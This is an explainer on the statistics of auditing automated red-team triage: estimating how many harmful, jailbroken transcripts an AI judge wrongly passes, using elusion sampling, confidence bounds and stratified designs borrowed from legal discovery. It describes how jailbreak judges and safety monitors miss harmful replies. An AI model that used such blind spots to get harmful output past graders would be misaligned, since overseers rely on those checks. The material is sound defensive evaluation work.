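# Estimating how many harmful red-team transcripts automated triage misses

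## What automated triage discards and which error rate matters

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find out what harmful output an attacker could get from it. Each attempt leaves a transcript, which is the full record of the prompts, the model's replies and any tool calls or media. Programs can now write the attacks and hold the conversations, so one exercise may produce thousands of transcripts, far more than a team can read. Teams usually handle this with automated triage, in which an automated grader, called the judge, labels every transcript harmful or benign, and people read only the ones labeled harmful. The judge may be a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model prompted to grade.

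The discard pile consists of the transcripts that the judge labels benign and that nobody is due to read. A harmful transcript in that pile is a miss. Estimating the number of misses is an old problem in medical screening and legal document review, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

### From attempt to discard pile

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool, is a typical pipeline. A researcher writes seed instructions, each briefly describing a scenario and a tactic. For each seed instruction, an "auditor" model converses with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools the scenario needs. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of dimensions (36 by default, including "user deception"), and people read the highest-scoring transcripts, which Anthropic calls "the most concerning". In the pilot run, 111 seed instructions and five auditor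 models produced 555 transcripts per target, or 7,770 across 14 targets. Many were probably tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In Petri, the researcher sets the cut-off by choosing where to stop reading. Other pipelines fix it in advance. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gave each reply three scores: compliance with the harmful request, relevance to the attacker's goal, and the share of expected harmful content it contained. They flagged a reply only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful content. This rule discards a reply that does well on two of the scores but falls just short on the other, along with the plain refusals.

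After triage, flagged transcripts go into reports and data sets, and the rest stay in storage. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three judge models vote on each candidate failure, and a fourth settles split votes. The exported data set contains only confirmed failures, so someone using it alone can't look for failures the judges missed.

### Why reading the flagged transcripts never reveals a miss

Reading the flagged transcripts shows how often the judge raised a false alarm, but not how many harmful transcripts it missed, because those are all among the unflagged transcripts. Having more people read the flagged transcripts, or read them more carefully, would not reveal the misses.

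A judge can look accurate when a team checks only the replies it flagged, yet miss most of the harmful ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 model replies from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark. Gao's figures imply that one judge, the small open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flagged 50 replies, of which 47 were harmful. A team that checked those 50 would have found only three false alarms. But the sample held about 270 harmful replies, and the judge passed about 223 of them as benign. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so a better prompt might have caught more, but checking only the flagged replies would not have shown that one was needed.

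Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans has a biopsy, so the 5 cases found among them correspond to about 50 among all 400. By the same reasoning, there are about 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore detects roughly 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

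According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unverified cases makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is, and worse at ruling it out in healthy people. Automated triage is the extreme case because nobody verifies any of the negatives. Leaving them out makes the judge appear to catch 100% of the harm, however much it missed. Some published studies still recheck only the flagged items. Anthropic advises Petri users to calibrate the judge on a small set of manually reviewed transcripts before scaling up. This helps estimate misses only if the set includes transcripts the judge would not flag.

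### The two-by-two table

Suppose an exercise produces 10,000 transcripts. The judge flags 400, and people find that 320 of them are harmful. Suppose the other 9,600 contain 192 more harmful ones, though nobody running the exercise would know this. The columns below give the reference label, which is the human label used to score the judge. It is often a majority vote or a decision reached after discussion.

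| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful (flagged) | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Judge: benign (discard pile) | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |
| Total | 512 | 9,488 | 10,000 |

All the usual rates come from these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all transcripts that are truly harmful | 512 / 10,000 | 5.12% |
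| Accuracy | share of all transcripts the judge labels correctly | (320 + 9,408) / 10,000 | 97.3% |
| Precision | share of flagged transcripts that are harmful | 320 / 400 | 80% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of harmful transcripts the judge flags | 320 / 512 | 62.5% |
| False-negative rate | share of harmful transcripts the judge misses | 192 / 512 | 37.5% |
| Specificity | share of benign transcripts the judge passes | 9,408 / 9,488 | 99.2% |
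| False-positive rate | share of benign transcripts the judge flags | 80 / 9,488 | 0.8% |
| Elusion rate, or false omission rate | share of the discard pile that is harmful | 192 / 9,600 | 2% |

After an ordinary review, the team knows the first row of the two-by-two table and the total of the second. It can calculate precision from these, but every other rate in the list also requires the number of harmful transcripts that triage missed (192 here), or an estimate of it.

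Accuracy is the least useful figure here, because a judge that labelled all 10,000 transcripts benign would be right 94.9% of the time and miss every harmful one. High accuracy can also hide misses in real validations. The three-score evaluator of Timm and colleagues agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, while its false-positive rate was 2.3%. They had partly balanced that sample by the evaluator's own verdicts, so the miss rate may differ in a run with the natural mix of harmful and benign transcripts.

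The attack success rate, the main number reported in most red-team studies, is the share of attempts counted as having produced harmful output. In the example, the judge's labels give a rate of 4%, which drops to 3.2% after human reviewers remove the 80 false alarms. The true rate is 5.12%, so the review made the reported rate less accurate even though every decision in it was correct, because the false alarms had been offsetting some of the misses. Gao recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which also gives 3.2%, but warns that this doesn't help when the judge's main fault is low recall.

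### How 2% and 37.5% can describe the same judge

The elusion rate and the false-negative rate have the same numerator, the 192 misses. One divides it by the size of the discard pile and the other by the number of harmful transcripts. In the language of probability, the first is the chance that a transcript is harmful given that the judge called it benign, and the second is the chance that the judge calls a transcript benign given that it is harmful. People confuse the two easily. A line of algebra connects them:

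elusion rate = false-negative rate × prevalence ÷ share of transcripts in the discard pile

With the example's figures, the elusion rate is 0.375 × 0.0512 ÷ 0.96 = 0.02. When harm is rare, the low prevalence keeps the elusion rate low however bad the judge is. Even a judge that flags nothing, and so misses every harmful transcript, has an elusion rate of only 5.12%, which is the prevalence.

The elusion rate also depends on how common harmful transcripts are. If they were ten times rarer and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the elusion rate would fall from 2% to about 0.19%. If they were ten times more common, it would rise to about 28%. The false-negative rate would be 37.5% in all three cases. So a fall in the elusion rate between two exercises may mean that the judge improved, or just that the target model produced harmful output less often.

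The elusion rate helps a team decide whether to read more of the discard pile. At 2%, a reader will get through about 50 transcripts for each miss found. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful transcripts from the exercise that never reached a human reader, which here is three in eight.

The word "elusion" comes from legal discovery, where parties to a lawsuit search large archives for relevant documents. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for a document-review product, defines it as the "error rate of the discard pile". Lawyers noticed years ago that this rate can be low even when a search misses most of the relevant documents. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) reproduces a comment by the researcher Herb Roitblat on a search through 699,082 documents. A random sample drawn before the search had 2 relevant documents in 1,507, and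 a sample of the rejected documents afterwards had 1 in 1,065, an elusion rate of about 0.1%. Roitblat compared the two proportions and estimated recall at 28%, which would mean the search had missed about 72% of the relevant documents. The estimate rests on only three relevant documents, and Roitblat pointed out that the difference between the samples was not statistically significant. True recall could have been much higher, but the low elusion rate was not evidence that it was.

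Favro, a court-appointed official, faced the same difficulty in a 2023 patent case. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, he notes that parties may agree to stop searching once elusion falls below a benchmark such as 2%, the rate in the worked example above, but that a low rate may not be good enough when the unread set is large and relevant documents are rare. One party had found 2 relevant documents in a sample of 2,397, an elusion rate of 0.08%. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the order, that rate implies about 530 relevant documents in an unread set that had grown to about 660,000. One additional search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. These figures don't give an exact false-negative rate, because the party had handed over other documents earlier, but Favro ordered it to review 50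 more documents.

Safety papers sometimes use the wrong denominator. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for models that take audio input, includes a two-by-two table comparing its judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. People labeled 186 of the replies unsafe, and the judge passed 3 of those. The text gives the false-negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%, when it should be 3/186, or 1.6%. The error matters little there because the judge caught nearly all the unsafe replies and over a third of the sample was unsafe. In the 10,000-transcript example, the same error would turn a false-negative rate of 37.5% into 1.9%.

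### What counts as harmful

All of these counts depend on a written rubric that defines "harmful" for the judge and the human labellers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models sort the same replies into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. For one set of 900 replies, the study's main judge classed 16.9% as compliance and 52.0% as something other than refusal. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no label has to decide how to count the evasive replies, and the attack success rate is about three times as high when every non-refusal counts as a success as when only compliance does.

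The most common borderline case is partial compliance, typically a warning or an apology followed by harmful detail. Recent rubrics tend to treat it as harmful if the detail is usable. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts partial help as harmful when someone could act on it, with or without a disclaimer. (Its judge missed 3 of 366 harmful replies, and the paper correctly uses 366 as the denominator.) Timm and colleagues likewise had their annotators label the substance of the whole reply and ignore disclaimers and compliant-sounding openings. If the request called for technical detail, a harmful reply also had to include enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. A sketchy but usable answer might therefore be harmful under the first rubric and benign under the second.

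People find these cases hard too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and reconciled their disagreements, but only 132 replies ended up labelled clearly safe or clearly harmful. The sample deliberately over-represented replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, so ordinary transcripts should be easier. In Bin Safi's study, human annotators agreed with the main judge on fewer than half of the replies it had classed as evasive. An opening refusal can mislead people as well as automatic judges. In two of 80 replies that Gao audited, a human annotator missed harmful content that came after the refusal.

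Rubrics also change after labelling has begun. Bin Safi had to decide how to label replies that explained how to protect card data when the request was for ways to steal it. Counting them as evasive instead of as refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points, and two further decisions brought the total rise to 16.3 points, with no change to the text. Full compliance stayed at about 22%, because the decisions concerned the line between refusal and evasion. A decision about partial compliance would directly affect the number of misses. Suppose that 96 of the 192 misses in the worked example are warnings followed by partial detail. If the rubric counts those as benign, the misses drop to 96, the elusion rate to 1% and the false-negative rate to 23%, although the judge's labels are the same. The rubric therefore has to be settled before anyone reads a sample from the discard pile,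 so that readers can't change the number of misses by revising it afterwards.

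## Theory: drawing a random sample from the discard pile

The direct way to estimate the number of misses is to read a random sample of the discard pile. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and they need it because searchers can badly misjudge how much they have missed. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, recounts a 1985 study of lawyers who searched some 40,000 documents about a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

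Roitblat's article proposed elusion as a new measure and borrowed its test from factory quality control. Reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents, and the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant document, a rule he calls "accept on zero". If the sample contains one, the team adjusts the search and draws a new sample. US courts later adopted the test to check compliance with Rule 26(g), which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before certifying that they have handed over what they should. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a court order for the test in a case where the parties had searched by keyword. By 2023, Favro was calling elusion testing "a standard quality assurance practice", according to Sidley.

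### From the sample to the false-negative rate

A red team will usually want an estimate as well as a pass or fail. The steps are:

1. Fix the rubric, the sample size and the contents of the discard pile.
2. List every transcript in the pile and let a random-number generator choose which ones to read.
3. Have people label the chosen transcripts by the same rubric that they use for flagged ones, and count the harmful ones.
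4. Divide that count by the sample size to get the elusion rate, and multiply by the size of the pile to get the number of misses.
5. Divide the misses by the sum of the misses and the confirmed findings, meaning the flagged transcripts that reviewers agreed were harmful.

If D is the size of the discard pile, n the sample size, x the number of harmful transcripts in the sample and C the number of confirmed findings, then

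misses ≈ D × x ÷ n

false-negative rate ≈ misses ÷ (misses + C)

In the running example, the judge discarded 9,600 transcripts, and reviewers confirmed 320 of the flagged ones as harmful. Suppose the team reads 500 discarded transcripts and finds 10 harmful ones. The elusion rate is then 2%, which gives an estimated 192 misses and a false-negative rate of 192/(192 + 320), or 37.5%. The team has already found 10 of the misses, so about 182 remain unread.

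Multiplying by D works only because every transcript in the pile had the same chance of selection. A team that samples some languages or lengths more heavily has to weight the results. A team that instead reads the transcripts scoring just below the judge's cut-off will probably find more misses per hour, but it can't scale that count up to the whole pile.

A random sample can be valid even if it contains none of the relevant documents that a targeted search finds, but even experienced people misunderstand this. Sidley reports that in the patent case, Favro doubted the elusion test because its sample of 2,397 documents had contained none of the 28 relevant documents that a later search found. But a sample of that size from 660,000 documents has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of those 28, and finding them was consistent with the projected total of about 530. The test's real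 weakness was imprecision, since with 2 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to about 2,000.

### How wide the interval is

A second sample of 500 from the same pile might easily contain 6 harmful transcripts, or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The procedure that produces it would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. For small counts, the safest choice is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its lower end is the elusion rate at which a sample of 500 would contain 10 or more harmful transcripts only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which the sample would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

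The false-negative rate rises steadily with the elusion rate, so the team can put each end of the interval through the same formula.

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Misses among 9,600 | 92 | 192 | 351 |
| False-negative rate, with 320 confirmed findings | 22% | 37.5% | 52% |

After reading 500 transcripts, the team can estimate that the judge misses between about a fifth and a half of the harmful ones. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the judge catches 90%. The calculation treats the 320 confirmed findings as an exact count, which is reasonable if people have read every flagged transcript and labelled them correctly. It also ignores that the team has read 5% of the pile, so it slightly overstates the uncertainty.

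The textbook formula that adds the same margin on either side of the estimate gives 0.8% to 3.2% here, and its upper end is too low by about 40 misses. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, criticize a related habit among lawyers, who often read about 2,400 documents because a calculator gives a "2% margin of error" for that number. That margin is two percentage points of the whole collection, so if only 2% of the documents are relevant, it is as large as the quantity the lawyers want to measure.

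An exact calculation gives a narrower interval than the calculator does. Grossman and Cormack find that 48 positives in a sample of 2,400 give an interval of 1.48% to 2.65%. In the running example, this would put the false-negative rate between 31% and 44%, even before adjusting for the team having read a quarter of the pile. Reading nearly five times as many transcripts would narrow the range from 30 percentage points to about 14.

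### When the sample contains no harmful transcript

Suppose instead that all 500 transcripts turn out to be benign. The estimate of the misses is zero, and the team may be tempted to report that the judge missed nothing. But if a share p of the pile is harmful, the chance that n random draws contain no harmful transcript is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

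p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 500 transcripts the bound is 0.6%, which still allows about 58 misses among the 9,600 and a false-negative rate of 58/378, or 15%. The table below applies the rule to other sample sizes, again with 320 confirmed findings.

| Transcripts read, all benign | Upper bound on elusion rate | Misses still possible | False-negative rate still possible |
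|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 288 | 47% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 115 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 58 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14 | 4% |

Some published bounds are higher because they come from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% above its upper end. This changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7. For a sample of 1,600 with no relevant documents, Grossman and Cormack give a two-sided bound of 0.23%, whereas the rule of three gives 0.19%. For the 500 benign transcripts, the two-sided upper bounds are about 71 misses and a false-negative rate of 18%.

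A discard pile can contain many misses even when a random sample from it contains none. In a legal search of 699,082 documents that e-Discovery Team discusses, the lawyer Ralph Losey sampled 1,065 of the rejected documents and found none that were "highly relevant", the only category he had set out to test. He reported elusion of zero. By the rule of three, a collection of that size could still have held nearly 2,000 such documents. The information scientist William Webber commented that it is "very difficult to place a reassuring upper bound on a very rare event" by random sampling. Losey replied that the law requires reasonable effort, not certainty. That may be enough for a court, but a red team that wants to know how much harm its judge missed still needs the upper bound.

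Reporting only the estimate also rewards small samples. If the true elusion rate is 2%, a sample of 50 contains no harmful transcripts about 36% of the time, while a sample of 500 almost always contains at least one.

### Choosing the sample size

Turning the zero-event formula round gives the number of transcripts a team must read, and find benign, to show that the elusion rate is no higher than some maximum:

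n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − maximum elusion rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Roitblat's table for his accept-on-zero test shows that, at 98% confidence, a maximum of 1% requires a sample of 390 documents, 0.1% requires 3,911, and 0.01% requires 39,119. Each tenfold cut in the maximum means reading about ten times as many documents.

A low elusion rate can occur alongside a high false-negative rate, so it makes more sense to choose the highest acceptable false-negative rate, f, and work back from it. The pile may then contain at most C × f ÷ (1 − f) misses, and dividing by D gives the maximum elusion rate. For the judge in the running example to miss no more than 10% of the harm, the pile may contain at most about 35 misses, an elusion rate of 0.37%. To show this at 95% confidence, the team would have to read 808 transcripts and find every one benign.

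Most judges that deserve to pass would fail this test. Suppose the pile holds only 19 misses, which makes the false-negative rate 5.6%, well within the target. A sample of 808 would include at least one miss about 80% of the time. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* works out the general case for a test meant to guarantee 70% recall. When relevant documents are rare, accept-on-zero needs a sample of about 12 divided by the prevalence, while estimating recall directly needs about 400 divided by the prevalence. But the test is more likely to fail a search than to pass it unless the true recall is above 94%.

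The remedy is a larger sample, which can contain a few misses and still meet the target. In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a guide from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, Lilith Bat-Leah gives an example in which reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. Her target of 75% recall allows at most 1,333 missed documents, an elusion rate of 1.33%. She expects the true rate to be about half that, and calculates that the upper end of the interval will stay below 1.33% if a sample of 1,078 contains no more than 7 relevant documents. The sample contains 3, which gives a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.81% for the elusion rate. That means between 60 and 810 missed documents, and recall between 83% and 99%.

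The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of confirmed findings as well as the sample. Bat-Leah also imagines a sample of 383 with 5 relevant documents, which implies between 400 and 3,000 misses in a pile of 100,000. If reviewers have already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If they have found only 4,000, it is between 57% and 91%. A red-team exercise with few confirmed findings therefore needs a larger sample to reach the same precision.

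A team also has to decide in advance how many times it will sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) criticises the common practice of testing the unread documents, resuming the search if the test fails, and testing again until it passes. Each repetition gives a lucky sample another chance to produce a pass. If an inadequate judge has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the adjustments between tests do not improve it, it has about a 23% chance of passing within five tries.

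Another method gives a guarantee without this problem, provided the judge gives scores, not just labels. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman draw documents at random until they have 10 relevant ones, then search, without using those 10 as a guide, until the search has found them all. They prove that recall will then be at least 70% in 95% of cases. A red team could do the same by drawing transcripts at random until it has 10 harmful ones, then lowering the judge's cut-off until the judge flags all 10. At the running example's prevalence of about 5%, people would have to read roughly 195 randomly drawn transcripts to find the 10. They would then have to read everything above the new cut-off, which could be most of the pile if the judge gave one of the 10 a very low score, or if one of them was a harmless transcript labelled harmful by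 mistake.

### Estimating recall from the discard pile alone

Lawyers disagree about whether an elusion sample is enough to estimate recall, which is one minus the false-negative rate. Its supporters favor it because it requires reading fewer documents. To estimate recall directly, a team draws documents at random from the whole collection until it has enough relevant ones, then counts how many of those the search found. Roitblat, in the comment that e-Discovery Team reproduces, says about 400 relevant documents are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. If 1% of the documents are relevant, the team has to read about 40,000 to find that many. He recommends estimating recall indirectly, from elusion, to avoid this reading. Bat-Leah makes a similar argument. In her example, a direct estimate with a five-point margin would probably take around 5,000 documents, while her elusion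 sample took 1,078.

In *eRecall*, Dimm argues that the indirect method does not reduce the sample size needed. The method estimates how many relevant documents there are in total and how many of them the search discarded, divides the second number by the first, and subtracts the result from one to get recall. Both estimates have sampling error, and the division can magnify it. In his later paper on acceptance testing, Dimm cites a simulation that used 385 documents for each estimate, at a prevalence of 1%, and produced recall figures that were wrong by 25 percentage points or more. He also reports a proof that an indirect estimate with a true margin of error of five percentage points needs at least as large a sample as a direct estimate.

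Dimm's argument applies only in part to triage. When people have read every flagged transcript, the number of confirmed findings is known, and only the discard pile needs sampling. This does save some reading, though less than Bat-Leah's comparison suggests. Her elusion sample of 1,078 documents gave an interval 16 points wide, while the direct sample would have given one 10 points wide. By a standard approximation, the elusion sample would need about 3,000 documents to match that width. The ratio of the elusion sample's size to the direct sample's is roughly the recall multiplied by the discard pile's share of the collection, so the saving shrinks as the judge's recall or the pile's share rises.

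The more damaging objection is that reviewers make mistakes about the documents they have already read. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers and so has an interest in stricter testing, gives an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his hypothetical collection, reviewers have marked 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and have left 4 million unread. An elusion sample implies that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, which puts recall at 76%. Forrest then supposes that samples of the other two groups reveal errors: 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. Recall is then only 37%.

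Real reviews have shown similar gaps. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues in which elusion samples overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in the instances he lists. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, which gave an estimated recall of 100%, while a blind expert review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Redgrave attributes the difference to relevant documents that human reviewers had read and rejected, which an elusion sample cannot include. Courts in litigation over Uber and over insulin prices have refused proposals to rely on elusion samples alone and ordered the parties to also sample the documents that reviewers had accepted and those they had rejected.

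In triage, the size of the effect depends on how many flagged transcripts the human reviewers clear. In the running example, they cleared 80. If 20 of those were harmful, the share of harmful transcripts that went unreported would rise only from 37.5% to about 40%. If a judge flagged thousands of transcripts and reviewers cleared most of them, the effect could be as large as in Forrest's example.

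Dimm proposes sampling the whole collection but stopping early when the result is clear. To test whether recall is above or below 75%, a team draws documents at random until it has 25 relevant ones. It accepts the search if the search had found at least 24 of them and rejects it if the search had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise it continues to 50, with tighter limits, and if necessary to 100, 200 and 400. Dimm set the limits so that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2.5% when the true recall is more than five points from 75%. At the running example's prevalence, finding the first 25 harmful transcripts would take about 490 draws. Going by Dimm's averages, reaching a verdict on a judge with 62.5% recall would take between 1,000 and 1,700 draws. This is more reading than the elusion sample of 500, but it protects against a bias that a larger elusion sample would not remove.

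### Reader errors and blind review

The intervals above account only for sampling error. They assume that the people who read the sample label it correctly, and legal experience gives little support for that. Roitblat's *Recall, Magical Thinking, and the Assessment of eDiscovery* (eDiscovery Science, 2016) reports a comparison in which two professional reviewers agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which human reviewers found, on average, between 50% and 59% of the relevant documents. Legal relevance is often vaguer than a good harm rubric, so red-team readers may do better. But Roitblat also points out that people's attention lapses when they are looking for something rare, and harmful transcripts should be rare in a discard pile.

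If readers recognise only 70% of the harmful transcripts in the sample of 500, the 10 they found imply about 14 in the sample and 274 in the pile, and the false-negative rate rises from 37.5% to 46%. Errors in the other direction can distort the estimate more, because nearly all of the sample is benign. If readers wrongly call 1% of the benign transcripts harmful, about 5 of the 10 they reported are false misses. Reading more transcripts narrows the interval but corrects neither error, so a team should have a second person check at least the transcripts that the first reader calls harmful or borderline.

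Readers who know that every transcript in the sample comes from the discard pile may expect them all to be benign and label the borderline ones accordingly. Dimm, who credits the point to David Lewis, notes that any such shift affects only the estimate of misses, because the sample contains only discarded transcripts. In an accept-on-zero test, a single borderline label can change the verdict. If the sample comes from the whole collection, a change in the reader's standard affects both flagged and discarded transcripts.

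Grossman and Cormack build this precaution into a model protocol, which they adapted from a 2018 court order in a price-fixing case over broiler chickens. The team draws 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked irrelevant and 1,600 that the software excluded from review. It shuffles the 2,400 together, and an expert labels them without seeing where each came from, how anyone labelled it before, or what score the software gave it. The team then scales the number of relevant documents found in each sample up to the size of the group it came from, and calculates recall from the totals. The misses and the confirmed findings are comparable because the same expert judged all three groups.

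A red team can adapt this by mixing its 500 discarded transcripts with, say, 100 confirmed findings and the 80 flagged transcripts that reviewers cleared, after removing the judge's labels and scores. The readers should not have reviewed the flagged transcripts the first time. Grossman and Cormack also suggest giving the same sample to a second team of equal skill to measure how well careful human review does by the same standard, though they knew of no one who had tried it.

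## Theory: stratified and weighted samples

A simple random sample describes the discard pile as a whole but gives little information about small groups within it. Suppose the 9,600 discarded transcripts in the running example divide into three groups, and misses are more common in the two smaller ones. The rates below are invented, though audits of real judges also find differences by language and length.

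| Group | Transcripts | Misses | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| Non-English | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Long | 600 | 57 | 9.5% |
| Whole pile | 9,600 | 192 | 2% |

A random sample of 500 would include about 31 long transcripts, of which about 3 would be misses. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 31 runs from 2% to 26%, or 12 to 155 misses among the 600 long transcripts. About one sample in twenty would contain no misses among its long transcripts, and the team might then wrongly conclude that the judge handles long transcripts well.

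### Sampling each group separately

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the team divides the pile into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The team must know every transcript's stratum before sampling, so it has to define the strata by something a program can determine, such as language, length or the judge's score. Each transcript must also belong to exactly one stratum, so in the example a long transcript counts as long whatever its language.

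If stratum h holds N_h transcripts, and reviewers read n_h of them and find x_h misses, then

misses ≈ sum over strata of N_h × x_h ÷ n_h

This estimate is right on average however the team divides the reading, as long as it reads some transcripts from every stratum and fixes the numbers in advance. The division does affect precision. The variance of the estimated total, which is the square of its standard error, is

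variance = sum over strata of N_h² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the labels in the stratum. For yes-or-no labels it is close to √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's elusion rate, which gives 0.071 for short English, 0.218 for non-English and 0.293 for long transcripts. Subtracting 1/N_h accounts for the transcripts that reviewers have already read. This correction matters only when reviewers read a large part of a stratum, and the standard errors below omit it unless noted.

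The simplest plan, proportional allocation, gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the pile. Of 500 reviews, about 365 go to short English transcripts, 104 to non-English and 31 to long. The standard error of the total is then about 59 misses, only slightly below the 60 for a simple random sample. Proportional allocation removes only the error from drawing too many or too few transcripts from a stratum, and most of the variation here is within the strata, since even among the long transcripts nine in ten are benign.

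Stratifying helps more when the strata separate harmful items from benign ones more sharply. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed different sampling plans on data sets that humans had already fully labelled. Three of the data sets recorded which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The researchers sorted the items into ten bands by an automatic judge's score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher for the same number of labels.

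### Neyman allocation

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the division that makes the variance of the total as small as possible. The number to read in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation:

n_h = n × N_h S_h ÷ (sum of N_j S_j over all strata)

In the example, N_h S_h is about 494 for short English transcripts, 436 for non-English and 176 for long ones. Dividing 500 reviews in those proportions gives about 223, 197 and 80. The standard error falls from 59 to about 49, and a proportional sample would need about 715 reviews to match it.

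The short English stratum receives the most reviews, despite its low miss rate, because it is the largest. Each miss found in that sample represents about 31 in the pile, while a miss in the long sample represents 7.5. A team that skipped the short English transcripts because they looked safe would have no basis for estimating the 35 misses among them.

Neyman's formula requires the miss rates that the team is trying to estimate, but rough guesses give most of its benefit. Suppose the team guesses 1%, 4% and 8% from earlier exercises, and the 1% guess, for the largest stratum, is twice the true rate. The team would then read about 278, 157 and 65 transcripts from the three strata, and the standard error would be about 51, compared with 49 for the best possible allocation.

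A team without earlier data can read a small pilot sample first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a design in which the team reads 10 items from every stratum, estimates each stratum's standard deviation and allocates the rest of the budget accordingly. A stratum with no errors in the pilot would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and receive almost no further reading. To prevent this, the method adds half an error and half a correct item to each stratum's counts.

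Ten transcripts per stratum are too few when harm is rare. In the example, the most likely pilot result is one miss among the long transcripts and none elsewhere. The method would then bring the totals to about 340, 104 and 56, close to proportional allocation, with a standard error of about 56. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the allocation after each label, also warns that very small pilots can distort the early choices, and recommends a minimum quota for every stratum.

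When pilot labels determine how many more transcripts are reviewed in each stratum, they can bias the estimate. If the pilot happens to find several misses in a stratum, that stratum gets many more reviews, which dilute the chance result. If it happens to find none, the stratum gets few further reviews, and the zero keeps most of its weight. A simple average of all the labels therefore tends to underestimate rare misses. Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the bias from such pooling on AttributedQA, a data set of human judgments on whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. When a pilot set the quotas, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of runs.

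One solution is to count the misses found in the pilot as known and use only the later sample to estimate the misses among the remaining transcripts. This removes the bias but uses the labels less efficiently. With proportional quotas, it raised the mean squared error by about 19% in the same experiments. Setting the quotas from the miss rates in an earlier exercise avoids the problem, because the current labels then don't affect the quotas.

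### What the sample shows about each stratum

Neyman allocation improves the estimate for the whole pile, but the estimates for individual strata can remain very uncertain.

| Stratum | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 223 | 1 | 31 | 1 to 173 |
| Non-English | 197 | 10 | 102 | 49 to 183 |
| Long | 80 | 8 | 60 | 27 to 113 |

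The intervals are the exact ones, scaled up to the size of each stratum. As rates, they run from 0.01% to 2.5% for short English, 2.5% to 9.1% for non-English and 4.4% to 18.8% for long transcripts. The team can say with some confidence that long transcripts contain a higher share of misses than short English ones, but it can't tell whether the share is also higher than for non-English ones.

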